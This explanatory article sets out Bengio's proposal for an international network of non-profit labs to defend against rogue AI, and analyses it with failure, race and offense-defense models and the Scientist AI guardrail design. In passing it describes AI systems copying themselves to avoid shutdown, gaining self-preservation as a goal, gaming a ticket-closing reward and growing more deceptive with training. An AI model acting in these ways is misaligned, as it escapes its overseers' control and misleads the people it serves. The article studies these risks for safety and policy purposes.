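# An international network of laboratories for safe and defensive AI

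## The proposal and the problem it answers

The international network of laboratories for safe and defensive AI is a proposal to spread research on artificial intelligence (AI) across several democracies, so that people's ability to defend themselves against a dangerous AI system does not depend on a single country or company, or on a change of government. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed it in 2023. The laboratories would be non-profit and would not answer to any single government, although governments would pay most of their costs. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them and set common rules. Their researchers would try to build AI systems that stay under human control, and use them to detect and block attacks by AI systems that are not under human control.

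The design responds to a dilemma about access to the most dangerous AI systems. If only a few laboratories may work with them, fewer people can misuse them or lose control of them, but whoever runs those laboratories holds a great deal of power. Licensing rules or limits on open-source release can concentrate power further. Bengio wanted to restrict access without letting a single party hold that power.

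### Why a Plan B

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) asked governments to invest in regulation, research on AI safety and research on countermeasures. He called the countermeasures Plan B, and the network is where people would develop them.

Bengio listed several ways regulation could fail. Some countries may have weak rules or none. Companies and armed forces that compete with rivals may skimp on safety. Terrorist and criminal groups will deliberately ignore the rules, and careless developers will break them by accident. Legislators may also get the rules wrong or pass them too late, because nobody yet knows the best way to measure a catastrophic risk from AI. More inspectors would help with careless developers, but would do little about a country that never signed up or a criminal group that works in secret. A second line of defence makes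 most sense for these cases. Even so, The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization* quotes him as saying that regulation can make a catastrophe less likely, later or smaller.

His other reason is the size of the stakes. He considers even the smallest probability of nuclear war, a potent bioweapon or human extinction unacceptable. Taken literally, this standard would also rule out the laboratories, because they would work on systems that, as he concedes, could go wrong. It would be more defensible to argue that the network is worth building if it removes more danger than it adds.

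Nobody knows how large the danger is. *National and International Security in an AGI Context* (Bengio, 2024) cites a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who had published machine-learning papers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey records only opinions about the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, publicly disagreed with the 2023 declaration that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio treats the disagreement as a reason for more research. That seems right for defences that would hurt nobody if the danger turned out to be small. The argument is weaker for building superhuman systems in secret, which the proposal probably also requires to some extent.

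He has kept to this premise since. In a July interview with GZERO Media (2026), he warned that AI was evolving faster than the institutions responsible for overseeing it.

### The terms of the proposal

Misalignment is the gap between what people want from an AI system and what the system pursues. Bengio compares it to a problem with contracts. No contract can list every circumstance, so a capable contractor can follow the wording and still leave the client unsatisfied. Similarly, a help-desk system rewarded in training for closing tickets may learn to close them without solving anyone's problem.

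A rogue AI is a powerful AI system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a human intended them. Examples include a system that designs a pathogen on a terrorist group's instructions and one that copies itself onto other computers to avoid a shutdown, though nobody asked it to. A system can acquire self-preservation as a goal while pursuing an ordinary one, because staying switched on helps with almost any task. The network Bengio proposes is not meant to address the harm AI systems do as badly made tools, for example by discriminating against women.

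Safe AI does not pursue harmful goals of its own, and people cannot easily use it to cause harm. An example would be a system that answers a chemist's questions, declines to design a nerve agent and has no means of acting by itself. Bengio points out that AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, which gives companies a reason to build systems that can. He also says that nobody yet knows how to build a system that is guaranteed to be safe.

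Defensive AI detects, blocks or limits harm that other AI systems do, or that people do with them. Bengio imagines millions of computer viruses, coordinated in a way no human team could devise. A defensive system would have to recognise the pattern and protect the machines under attack faster than human experts could. He argues that people facing an adversary more intelligent than themselves need help that is also more intelligent than they are. Defensive AI therefore has to be safe first, because otherwise the defenders may create the kind of threat they are trying to stop.

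A single point of failure is one laboratory, country or authority whose failure would defeat the whole defence. If one laboratory is years ahead of all others and creates a rogue AI by accident, nobody else has a system that can match it. Bengio also applies the term to a set of laboratories under one strong-handed authority and to a company that keeps an important discovery to itself. He wants several laboratories to share their progress so that the defence doesn't depend on a lone leader. He also wants them to be independent of a strong-handed authority, because adding more laboratories under the same authority would not remove that point of failure.

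### The design in outline

Each laboratory would be an independent non-profit organisation with one mission, the safe defence of humanity against rogue AI. Bengio rejects a for-profit form. He grants that a company could raise money faster, but argues that its investors would expect growing revenue and market share, which would give it reason to withhold discoveries and to sell autonomous products before they were safe.

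A government that funds a laboratory may want to use the results against foreign rivals or its opponents at home. Bengio therefore wants several democracies to negotiate the funding together, so that they can agree to rule out such uses. The laboratories would still work closely with the members' national-security agencies, which would have to deploy any defences the research produced. Capture, the takeover of a laboratory's aims by a government, company or faction, looks most likely in this relationship. Bengio identifies the danger and calls for checks and balances, but does not specify who would appoint a laboratory's directors or what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

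The umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories' work, set their governance and safety standards, and perhaps pool part of the funding and the compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models). It would also coordinate with a body that would represent all countries, including dictatorships, and set safety standards for everyone. Bengio suggests a link to the United Nations. The network would share some of its safety methods with all countries, and would share discoveries with harmless uses, such as those in medicine, with universities and companies.

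The laboratories would keep secret their defensive methods and any advances in AI capability they made along the way. Bengio expects the makers of a rogue AI to rely on the latest published research, so laboratories that share unpublished advances only among themselves should stay ahead. This assumption fits a criminal group working from public papers, but it fits badly with an accident inside a leading AI company, whose own unpublished work may be ahead of the literature. Bengio also observes in the same essay that only a few corporations develop frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general ability. To defend against a rogue AI from one of those companies, the network would have to match the companies themselves, which is a much larger undertaking.

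Bengio uses an argument from machine learning to explain why the members should be democracies. A system trained by maximum likelihood relies entirely on the single explanation that best fits its data, while a Bayesian system considers every plausible explanation and weights each by its probability. Suppose the evidence about a new model fits "harmless" slightly better than "dangerous". A maximum-likelihood decision-maker releases the model. A Bayesian one still gives "dangerous" a good deal of weight, considers how much worse that outcome would be, and holds the model back. In his analogy, dictators decide in the maximum-likelihood way, while democracies come closer to the Bayesian one because they have to hear many views. The analogy is attractive, but the essay doesn't support it with actual decisions by either kind of government. Bengio also argues, more simply and more convincingly,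 that a regime mainly concerned with keeping power will think less about risks to everyone else.

### What "geopolitical instability" covers

Three political dangers run through the case for the network, and they call for different protection.

One risk is that a leading democracy turns authoritarian. If that country holds the most advanced AI systems, its new rulers inherit them, along with surveillance and policing tools that could make their rule very hard to end. The network would keep comparable systems in the other member countries, so that if one turns authoritarian, a balance of power remains among the rest.

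Another risk is an arms race, in which states or companies neglect safety for fear of coming second. The proposal addresses this with rules that forbid the laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance.

A state could also cut others off from AI that it controls. The 2023 essay addresses this only indirectly, through the concern that power would become concentrated in a few rich countries at the expense of the Global South. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes dependence on two dominant powers central to its case. Under the proposal, members would hold the capability themselves and share safety methods and beneficial applications with countries outside the group.

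The protection against a democratic collapse looks the strongest of these, provided the other members have working systems in their own countries and not just a promise of access. The protection against an arms race is weaker because the rules bind only members. A government outside the group cannot easily tell a secret defensive programme from a secret weapons programme, and may speed up its own work in response.

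### How the idea developed

Researchers had asked for large public AI projects before, mostly for other reasons. In a survey of European AI policy, Stix (2021) traces the call for a "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, in 2017. CERN is the European organisation for particle physics, where thousands of scientists from many countries work on shared machines. In a *New York Times* article that Asharq Al-Awsat republished, Marcus complained that university laboratories were too small to build a machine that could really read, and that corporate ones concentrated on narrow problems such as where to place advertisements. He wanted an international project that would share its results with the world. Like Bengio, he hoped to make AI a public good, but his article was about progress in AI and he did not discuss rogue systems.

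Two European campaigns from 2018 are closer to the network in form. The European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) aimed to connect strong research centres in different countries, and the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE) proposed a distributed group of laboratories with an emphasis on trustworthy AI. According to Stix, supporters of both agreed to press for shared computing resources "at Google scale". People were therefore already proposing many sites with common infrastructure five years before Bengio's essay, but these campaigns had a different purpose, which was to keep European research competitive.

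The American version was a single institute. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) took up a recommendation made the year before by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute at a US university, possibly with satellite centres. Like-minded governments would fund and govern it jointly, with the National Science Foundation, a US federal research agency, as its anchor. One stated benefit was reinforcing American leadership. By Bengio's standard, the institute would be a single point of failure, because a hostile US government could disable it regardless of what the other members thought.

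In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, given to the US Senate on 25 July 2023, Bengio (2023) described four conditions for an AI system to do major harm: someone has access to it, it is misaligned, it has enough intellectual power, and its actions reach far enough into the world. Defensive countermeasures work mainly on the last condition, by improving society's ability to prevent or limit damage. Bengio asked for secure, decentralised laboratories under multilateral oversight, with investment on the scale of the space programme. He argued that a network with independent lines of research would probably be more efficient than one centre, and more robust if it spanned several countries.

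Bengio (2023) was later more specific about secrecy and membership in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, written for a 3 August meeting of a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, a US government advisory body. The laboratories would run much like academic ones, except that their research would be classified and shared only within the network. The members might be the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Although China had no place in Plan B, the statement made talks with China the first priority for regulation, including a commitment by both sides not to use powerful AI in military attacks or to destabilise each other. The September essay, which he had already submitted, refers to a cooperative group of democracies and does not mention the Five Eyes. It also describes the umbrella organisation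 and its tie to a global body.

By the end of 2025, Bengio's emphasis had changed. In 2023 he had sorted harms into deliberate misuse, unintended damage and loss of control, and had treated concentration of power as a danger that the network's design must avoid. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists it among three kinds of catastrophe: weak actors could use AI to spread chaos, strong ones could use it to concentrate power, and people could lose control of a rogue AI. His remedy is also broader, as he now wants societies to manage the most powerful AI as a global public good. In slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, he wrote that market forces and national competition alone cannot manage it, and called for treaties with technology to verify compliance. A closed group with classified defences is a little hard to reconcile with that language, though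 Bengio had already promised in the 2023 essay that some safety methods would go to every country.

Bengio has also become more direct about building AI systems. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that, The Logic reports, is developing an AI tool for research that can also act as a guardrail for other systems. He also co-wrote the *Blueprint*, which, according to Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 66*, argues that a coalition of middle powers could produce its own frontier models. Middle powers are countries with real AI talent and resources, but not enough to sustain frontier development alone.

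### Who holds frontier AI

Such a coalition would face a concentration of AI compute and spending in the United States. In November 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimated that the United States had about 75% of global AI compute. It expected US companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year, compared with nearly $100 billion in China.

Rule-making showed a similar pattern in mid-2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, over five weeks in June and July the chief executives of the three leading US AI companies published proposals that together amounted to a plan for governing the technology, backed by no treaty or vote. China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization to address the same questions from the perspective of the Global South.

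## Whether many laboratories are safer than one

If a handful of companies in one country run most of the world's frontier AI, adding a public laboratory elsewhere seems an obvious improvement, but whether there should be five is less clear. Each additional laboratory that builds powerful systems is another place where researchers could lose control of a system or a government could seize one. The case for a network depends on whether the other laboratories could contain the damage if either happened.

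### Four reasons for spreading the work

Bengio gives four reasons for doing the research in several countries. It dilutes power, and it provides a backup if one member's democracy collapses or its laboratory creates a rogue AI. Research also goes faster when several groups pursue independent approaches and share what they find. Finally, many governments may have to cooperate to deploy the defences, because computer viruses cross borders as easily as biological ones.

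The argument from deployment is the weakest of these. Many governments have to take part in deployment, but one laboratory could supply protective software to all of them. A government might still refuse to run a foreign laboratory's AI on its power grid if none of its own experts could examine it. A national laboratory would employ such experts, but a good testing institute could too, and would probably cost much less.

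The argument from discovery is better. Bengio expects a mixture of mild competition and collaboration, which he calls "coopetition", and points out that a few laboratories made the first advances behind deep learning, the method that underlies modern AI. This example supports a network of four or five members better than one of thirty. It also comes from academic research, where people published openly and failed experiments endangered nobody. It doesn't address cost either, and a single large site may be cheaper.

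A network can dilute power or provide backup only if its members are similar in strength. To dilute power, the members must also be able to refuse orders. Five laboratories that depend on the umbrella organisation for their chips might all have to obey whoever controls that organisation.

### A simple model of failure

An illustrative calculation shows how good the backup has to be. Suppose that, over some period, each laboratory has probability p of failing, meaning that it creates a rogue AI or that somebody takes it over and uses its systems for harm. Suppose too that the failures are independent, so one laboratory's failure makes another's no more likely. With n laboratories, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that all fail is pⁿ.

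The table uses p = 5%, an arbitrary figure that nobody has measured. The last column gives the level that the remaining defenders' chance of losing must stay below for the network to be safer than one laboratory. It assumes that the failure of a lone laboratory always ends in catastrophe.

| Laboratories | At least one fails | All fail | Defenders must lose less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | – |
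| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% | 51% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% | 35% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% | 22% |
| 10 | 40.1% | effectively 0% | 12% |

With five laboratories instead of one, it is almost impossible that all of them fail, but more than four times as likely that at least one does. If the other four lose to the rogue AI 10% of the time, the risk of catastrophe is 2.3%, less than half the risk with a single laboratory. If they lose half the time, the risk is 11.3%, more than double that of a single laboratory.

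Nobody knows the value of p, but the break-even point hardly depends on it and is roughly 1/n when p is small. With p = 1%, the other members of a five-laboratory network still have to lose less than about 20% of the time. The break-even point does depend on the assumption that a lone laboratory's failure is always catastrophic, which favours the network. If ordinary measures, such as cutting the power, would stop half of those failures, a lone laboratory's risk would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the other members would have to lose less than 11% of the time.

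The calculation does not support making the network as large as possible. A failure somewhere is nearly twice as likely among ten laboratories as among five, so the additional members have to make containment considerably more reliable just to compensate for the failures they add.

### Failures with a common cause

It is optimistic to assume that the laboratories fail independently. Suppose that one fifth of each laboratory's 5% risk comes from a cause that would make all of them fail together. The probability that all of them fail then cannot fall below 1%, however many laboratories join. For five laboratories, this is about 32,000 times the figure in the table. The break-even point stays near 22%, because some failures now coincide and the chance of at least one drops slightly, to 19.4%. But the best achievable result is much worse, because even a network that always contained a failure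 at a single laboratory could only cut the risk from 5% to 1%.

Shared code could make several laboratories fail at once. If five laboratories train their systems with the same software and check them with the same safety test, a flaw that hides a harmful goal in one system will probably do so in all five. Political ties could also cause a shared failure. Members that buy their chips from the same ally would lose their supply together if that ally turned hostile, which is one of the dangers the network is supposed to guard against.

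*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy AI that carries safety risks. Where moving first brings an advantage, firms may deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more correlated. The result applies to the network only to the extent that its members compete to be first.

A network could deliberately keep some methods separate. Laboratories could warn each other about flaws and exchange test results while at least two kept their own training software and their own checks for harmful goals. They would duplicate some work and gain less from pooling discoveries. Bengio wants both independent approaches and shared progress, so the proposal has to specify how much of one to give up for the other.

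### Rogue AI from outside the network

The calculation so far counts only failures that the laboratories cause themselves. It omits the network's main purpose, which is to stop a rogue AI that somebody else creates.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a rogue AI from outside, and that a lone defensive laboratory would lose to it half the time and five laboratories 30% of the time. Going from one laboratory to five then lowers the outside risk from 10% to 6%. If five laboratories also lose 30% of the time to a rogue AI from one of their own members, the inside risk rises from 5% to 6.8%. The total risk, ignoring the small chance that both happen, falls from 15% to 12.8%, so the network is safer overall even though it fails the 22% test.

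The result reverses if five laboratories are no better than one at stopping an outside attack, because the other four then add only their own risk of failure. Similarly, building no laboratory is safer than building one if outside threats are rare or a defensive laboratory can do little about them. The case for the network is therefore strongest for someone who thinks that companies or criminals will probably create a rogue AI anyway, and that good defences would usually stop it.

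The calculation also omits theft. Thieves who break into one site could take what all the laboratories have shared, so the risk of theft also grows with the number of sites. And the calculation holds p fixed as laboratories join, although competition between them could raise p.

### Staying close in capability

Bengio relies on shared research to keep the members close enough in capability to back each other up, but sharing may not be enough. A laboratory needs compute to turn a method into a working system, so a member with a tenth of the leader's chips could read every result and still fall behind. Delays in sharing matter too, particularly if AI systems speed up AI research. A laboratory that kept a discovery to itself for three months could use it to make the next one before anybody else started.

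Matching a rogue AI's capability may also not be enough if the AI comes from inside the network. Keeping defensive methods secret from outsiders does not help, because the laboratory that failed already has them and the AI that escaped from it may too. The other laboratories would then be fighting an opponent that knows their defences, so they would probably lose more often than against an equally capable outsider.

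Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind itself makes unsafe development more likely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on their position in the race and on the players' earlier interactions. Once the analysis accounted for these factors, participants' measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict unsafe choices. The finding comes from exploratory analyses of a game, which differs greatly from a national laboratory. Still, a director whose laboratory has fallen to last place could plausibly be tempted to skip a safety test.

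### Whether defence can beat attack

Laboratories can contain an equally capable rogue AI only if a defender can stop an attacker of equal strength. Bengio himself has doubts about this in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he answers the argument that if everybody had a highly capable AI, the good ones would defeat the bad ones because there are more good people. He replies that a majority of good AI systems might not defeat a minority of rogue ones, because the rogue systems could choose a form of attack that favours the attacker. His example is a biological weapon, which an attacker can develop secretly and release all at once while the defender struggles to find a cure. The network relies on a smaller version of the argument he rejects, with a few well-run laboratories in place of everybody.

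The answer may change as attackers and defenders become more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, expect that in several kinds of conflict, growth in both sides' investments will help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model of software attacks shows why. A defender's systems contain N undiscovered vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can't use any that the defender also finds, so it keeps A × (N − D)/N on average. Suppose N = 10 and both sides find the same number. If each finds one, the attacker keeps 0.9 on average. This average peaks at 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to zero when each finds all ten. It rises at first because the two sides mostly find different vulnerabilities, and falls later because the defender misses few.

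To extend the example to a network, suppose the attacker finds two of the ten vulnerabilities and each of five defensive laboratories also finds two. If the laboratories divide the search without overlap, they find all ten and the attacker is left with none. If they search independently at random, the attacker is left with about 0.7 vulnerabilities on average. If they all use the same tool and find the same two, the average is 1.6, the same as with one laboratory. A network that wants to protect software therefore has good reason to coordinate its work and use different tools.

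The model assumes that no new vulnerabilities appear during the contest, but real developers keep introducing them as they write new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders would have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, but in practice somebody has to install the repair on every affected computer. Bengio's point about many governments deploying the defences matters here because a laboratory's discovery protects nobody until they do.

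Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. A defender who fully covers a point of attack must be able to hold it. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. Until the defender has invested that much, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Finally, the attack as a whole must depend on success at one or more individual points. Software meets these conditions reasonably well, and so does a land border that an army can eventually guard along its whole length.

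Missile defence probably does not become more effective when attacker and defender expand equally. If a defender fires one interceptor at each missile and 80% of interceptors hit, then on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. Doubling both sides therefore doubles the damage. The defender could avoid this only by packing interceptors so densely that no missile could pass, but they would then get in each other's way.

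Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research, but their conditions suggest that Bengio was right to worry. A vaccine covers only one pathogen or a few related ones, so defenders would have trouble covering every point of attack against someone who can design new pathogens. Measures that work against many pathogens at once, such as filtering indoor air, come closer to doing so, but they take years to install.

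The value of additional laboratories therefore depends on the threat. Five coordinated laboratories could plausibly keep their losses from software attacks below the 22% in the failure model, at least once their tools find most vulnerabilities. Against engineered pathogens, a laboratory may contribute most by helping governments stop anyone from acquiring the ability to make them, and it is much less clear that five laboratories would do that better than one.

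### Whether more laboratories race harder

The failure model assumes that each laboratory's risk stays the same as the number of laboratories grows. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to expect that risk to rise. In its model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

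Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. The expected loss is ε/n, because the added danger matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), two teams cause a disaster 50% of the time and five teams 80% of the time.

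A network with more teams need not be more dangerous, because the number of teams matters only through en, the product of enmity and the number of teams. Five teams with enmity 0.4 are as safe as two teams with enmity 1, and at 0.2 all five take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Bengio's design includes the first and third of these.

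In the model, however, sharing can also increase the danger, because laboratories that work together closely will know how capable the others are. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes fewer precautions the smaller its lead over the runner-up. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five. The network needs its members to be close in capability so that they can back each other up, but this is also when fully informed rivals take the fewest precautions.

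Lower enmity can more than offset the risk added by information. According to the same formulas, five fully informed teams are safer than five ignorant and hostile ones once the informed teams' enmity drops below about 0.83. At an enmity of 0.2, the informed teams' risk of disaster is still high, at 39%, so friendlier relations would not remove the need for enforceable safety rules.

The model also has a case in which more teams are safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more for winning than taking risks, only weak teams cut corners. The more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. This case would not apply to a network that shared its research, because its members would know too much about each other.

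All of these results assume that the teams race once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Knowledge about safety advances at a fixed rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can occur, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

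In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information has the opposite effect. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while before deploying it, because a firm that breaks restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Laboratories in a network would work alongside each other for years, which is closer to this model than to a single race, so letting members inspect each other's work is likely to make them safer. An umbrella organisation could also help in the intermediate cases by giving each laboratory a reason to expect restraint from the others. However, the model covers only two profit-making firms, and five laboratories are harder to keep track of.

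Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why competing companies go too fast. A company bears only part of the harm that its speed may cause, and arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. In the model, each company decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower gives researchers more time to learn about safety, so a month of delay usually reduces the danger.

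A company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by more than Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. Under a single rule that set the same pace for all of them, the delay would be justified if the reduction exceeded r. In Gan's example with three companies, the companies' threshold is 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. It is 5.0% with two companies and 10.6% with four.

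At these thresholds, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Under a common rule it is 6%. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, and the 75% is an input taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he sets that input to 25% instead, the risk under a common rule falls to 3.8%. He also normalises the danger so that adding a company does not by itself increase it. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may go slower as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated, from one company to five.

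Gan's two causes correspond fairly closely to two features of Bengio's design. A non-profit laboratory has no commercial prize to win, and a laboratory whose mission is to defend humanity should count all the harm it might do. In the three-company example, removing the prize alone lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, and making each company count all the danger from its own research lowers it to 33%. If the example is a guide, the ban on profit would reduce the risk more than the mission statement would. Directors of non-profit laboratories may still want to be first, to gain a larger budget or a scientific reputation.

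Sharing could remove both causes. If every laboratory shares its discoveries about capability immediately, none can get ahead. Each laboratory's work then advances all of them, so each has to consider the whole danger. In Gan's model, they slow down to the pace of the common rule. He derives this for companies that publish everything, and warns that publication would also help foreign rivals. Bengio's laboratories would reduce this problem by sharing only with each other. Gan also warns that delays before sharing and research kept private each restore part of the head start, and this still applies to Bengio's laboratories.

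Safety standards would reduce risk less on their own than with a limit on the speed of research. In Gan's model, when every company has to raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies also raise the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits their speed. An umbrella organisation would therefore need authority over the pace of research as well as the safety tests.

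Members can slow each other down in this way, but they cannot slow companies outside the network. If one of Gan's three companies cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is just over a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. The companies, at least, would also see a network as another competitor.

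Whether an additional competitor does harm depends on how it behaves. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. But the economists also find that cautious public entry can improve matters in some circumstances, as can mergers and binding commitments. A network of careful public laboratories could therefore help, but one that hurried to match the leading companies would be much like another racing firm.

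Countries outside the network might also react badly. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum post, argues that any front-runner threatens states that lack adequate assurances, and that some of them might consider military action before it gains a decisive lead. The post recommends one shared programme under multilateral oversight. Spreading laboratories among allied democracies does little to address this worry, because a rival government would still see them as one bloc.

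### When one laboratory acts alone

A different problem can arise even when enmity is low and everybody means well. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects all the others. If each member acts on its own judgement, the group will take the action more often than it should, because one member who overestimates the benefits is enough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, in which the winner may be the bidder who overvalued the item. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist’s curse* gives a standard example, the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

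The network's action might be publishing a defensive method or starting to train a much more capable system. Suppose the action is harmful, and each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. A lone laboratory goes ahead 5% of the time. If any of five laboratories can go ahead without asking the others, at least one does so 22.6% of the time, the same figure as in the failure model. A common mission does not reduce this risk, because Bostrom and colleagues already assume that everybody wants the common good.

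If three of the five laboratories have to approve the action, and their errors are independent, they wrongly approve it only about 0.12% of the time, roughly one-fortieth as often as a lone laboratory would. Several laboratories are therefore safer than one if they have to agree, but more dangerous if each can act alone. The benefit of joint approval shrinks if they all rely on the same test, because they will then tend to make the same mistake. Effective Altruism Concepts also suggests that members discuss the action first, or adopt a norm of deferring to the others.

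Bostrom and colleagues call their general remedy a principle of conformity. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, objects that they concede the historical record does not support the principle. People who acted without general approval have sometimes been right. Requiring agreement can also block useful actions. If all five laboratories had to approve a safe and valuable release, and each wrongly objected 5% of the time, they would block it 22.6% of the time. Waiting for agreement is a particular problem for defence, because a laboratory that detects an attack may have only hours to respond.

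The danger of acting alone is greatest when nobody can undo the action. A laboratory cannot take back a published method, and it may not be able to recover a system that has copied itself elsewhere. It takes much less risk when it switches off its own system or warns the other members. The network could therefore require joint approval for publication and for training more capable systems, while allowing any laboratory to stop its own work or warn the others without permission.

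## What the laboratories would work on

Before a laboratory asks the others to approve a more capable system, it needs some reason to believe that the system is safe, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check. Bengio's 2023 essay states the network's mission but only roughly outlines its research. The work would have three parts: building AI that is safe by design, building defences against harmful AI, and measuring how dangerous a system is. Bengio has since worked out a design for safe AI in some detail. Most of the evidence on defences and measurement comes from other researchers.

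### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. LawZero is now trying to build it. The paper argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to act, and goals. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but cannot act. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only by stating probabilities.

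The design has two components. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data, and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(Y | X, theory)

Suppose a server has stopped responding. The world model assigns a 70% probability that a faulty update is the cause and a 30% probability that an attack is. A second server has a 10% chance of failing within the hour if the cause is the update, and an 80% chance if it is an attack. The inference machine calculates the overall chance that the second server will fail as 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%. A system that used only the most likely explanation would calculate 10%, and its operator might not bother to disconnect the second server.

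A theory is more probable if it predicts the data well and less probable if it is complicated. Ten extra bits of description cut its starting probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Bengio and colleagues think this makes hidden agendas unlikely, because a theory that contained secret instructions would be longer and probably predict the data less well. They accept that the question needs more research.

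Nobody could list every theory, so a neural network would approximate the sum over all of them. More computing power should bring the approximation closer to the one correct answer. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with today's systems, which some experiments suggest become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

Scientist AI would also treat text differently from a language model, which learns what people tend to write, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI's training data would record "the bridge is safe" only as something an engineer wrote. The system would then estimate separately whether the bridge is safe, since the engineer may have written this because it is true or for another reason, such as being paid to.

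Several features are meant to keep Scientist AI from having goals. It would learn from a fixed set of data and could improve only by changing its internal parameters. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train agents, instead rewards a system for the results of its actions, so the system can gain by changing the world. Scientist AI would also keep no memory between questions. If a forecast might cause the event it predicts, such as a bank run, the operator could ask for the probability in an imaginary world where nobody reads the answer.

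Bengio and colleagues want the system to reject questions that ask for a probability given a contradictory condition. Calculating a conditional probability involves dividing by the probability of the condition, so an impossible condition gives zero divided by zero. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, and a hidden preference could determine which one the system gives.

### From a probability to a decision

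For the network, the most important use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail that checks what another AI system is about to do. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI considers the plausible meanings of the safety rule, estimates the probability that the action would violate the rule under at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

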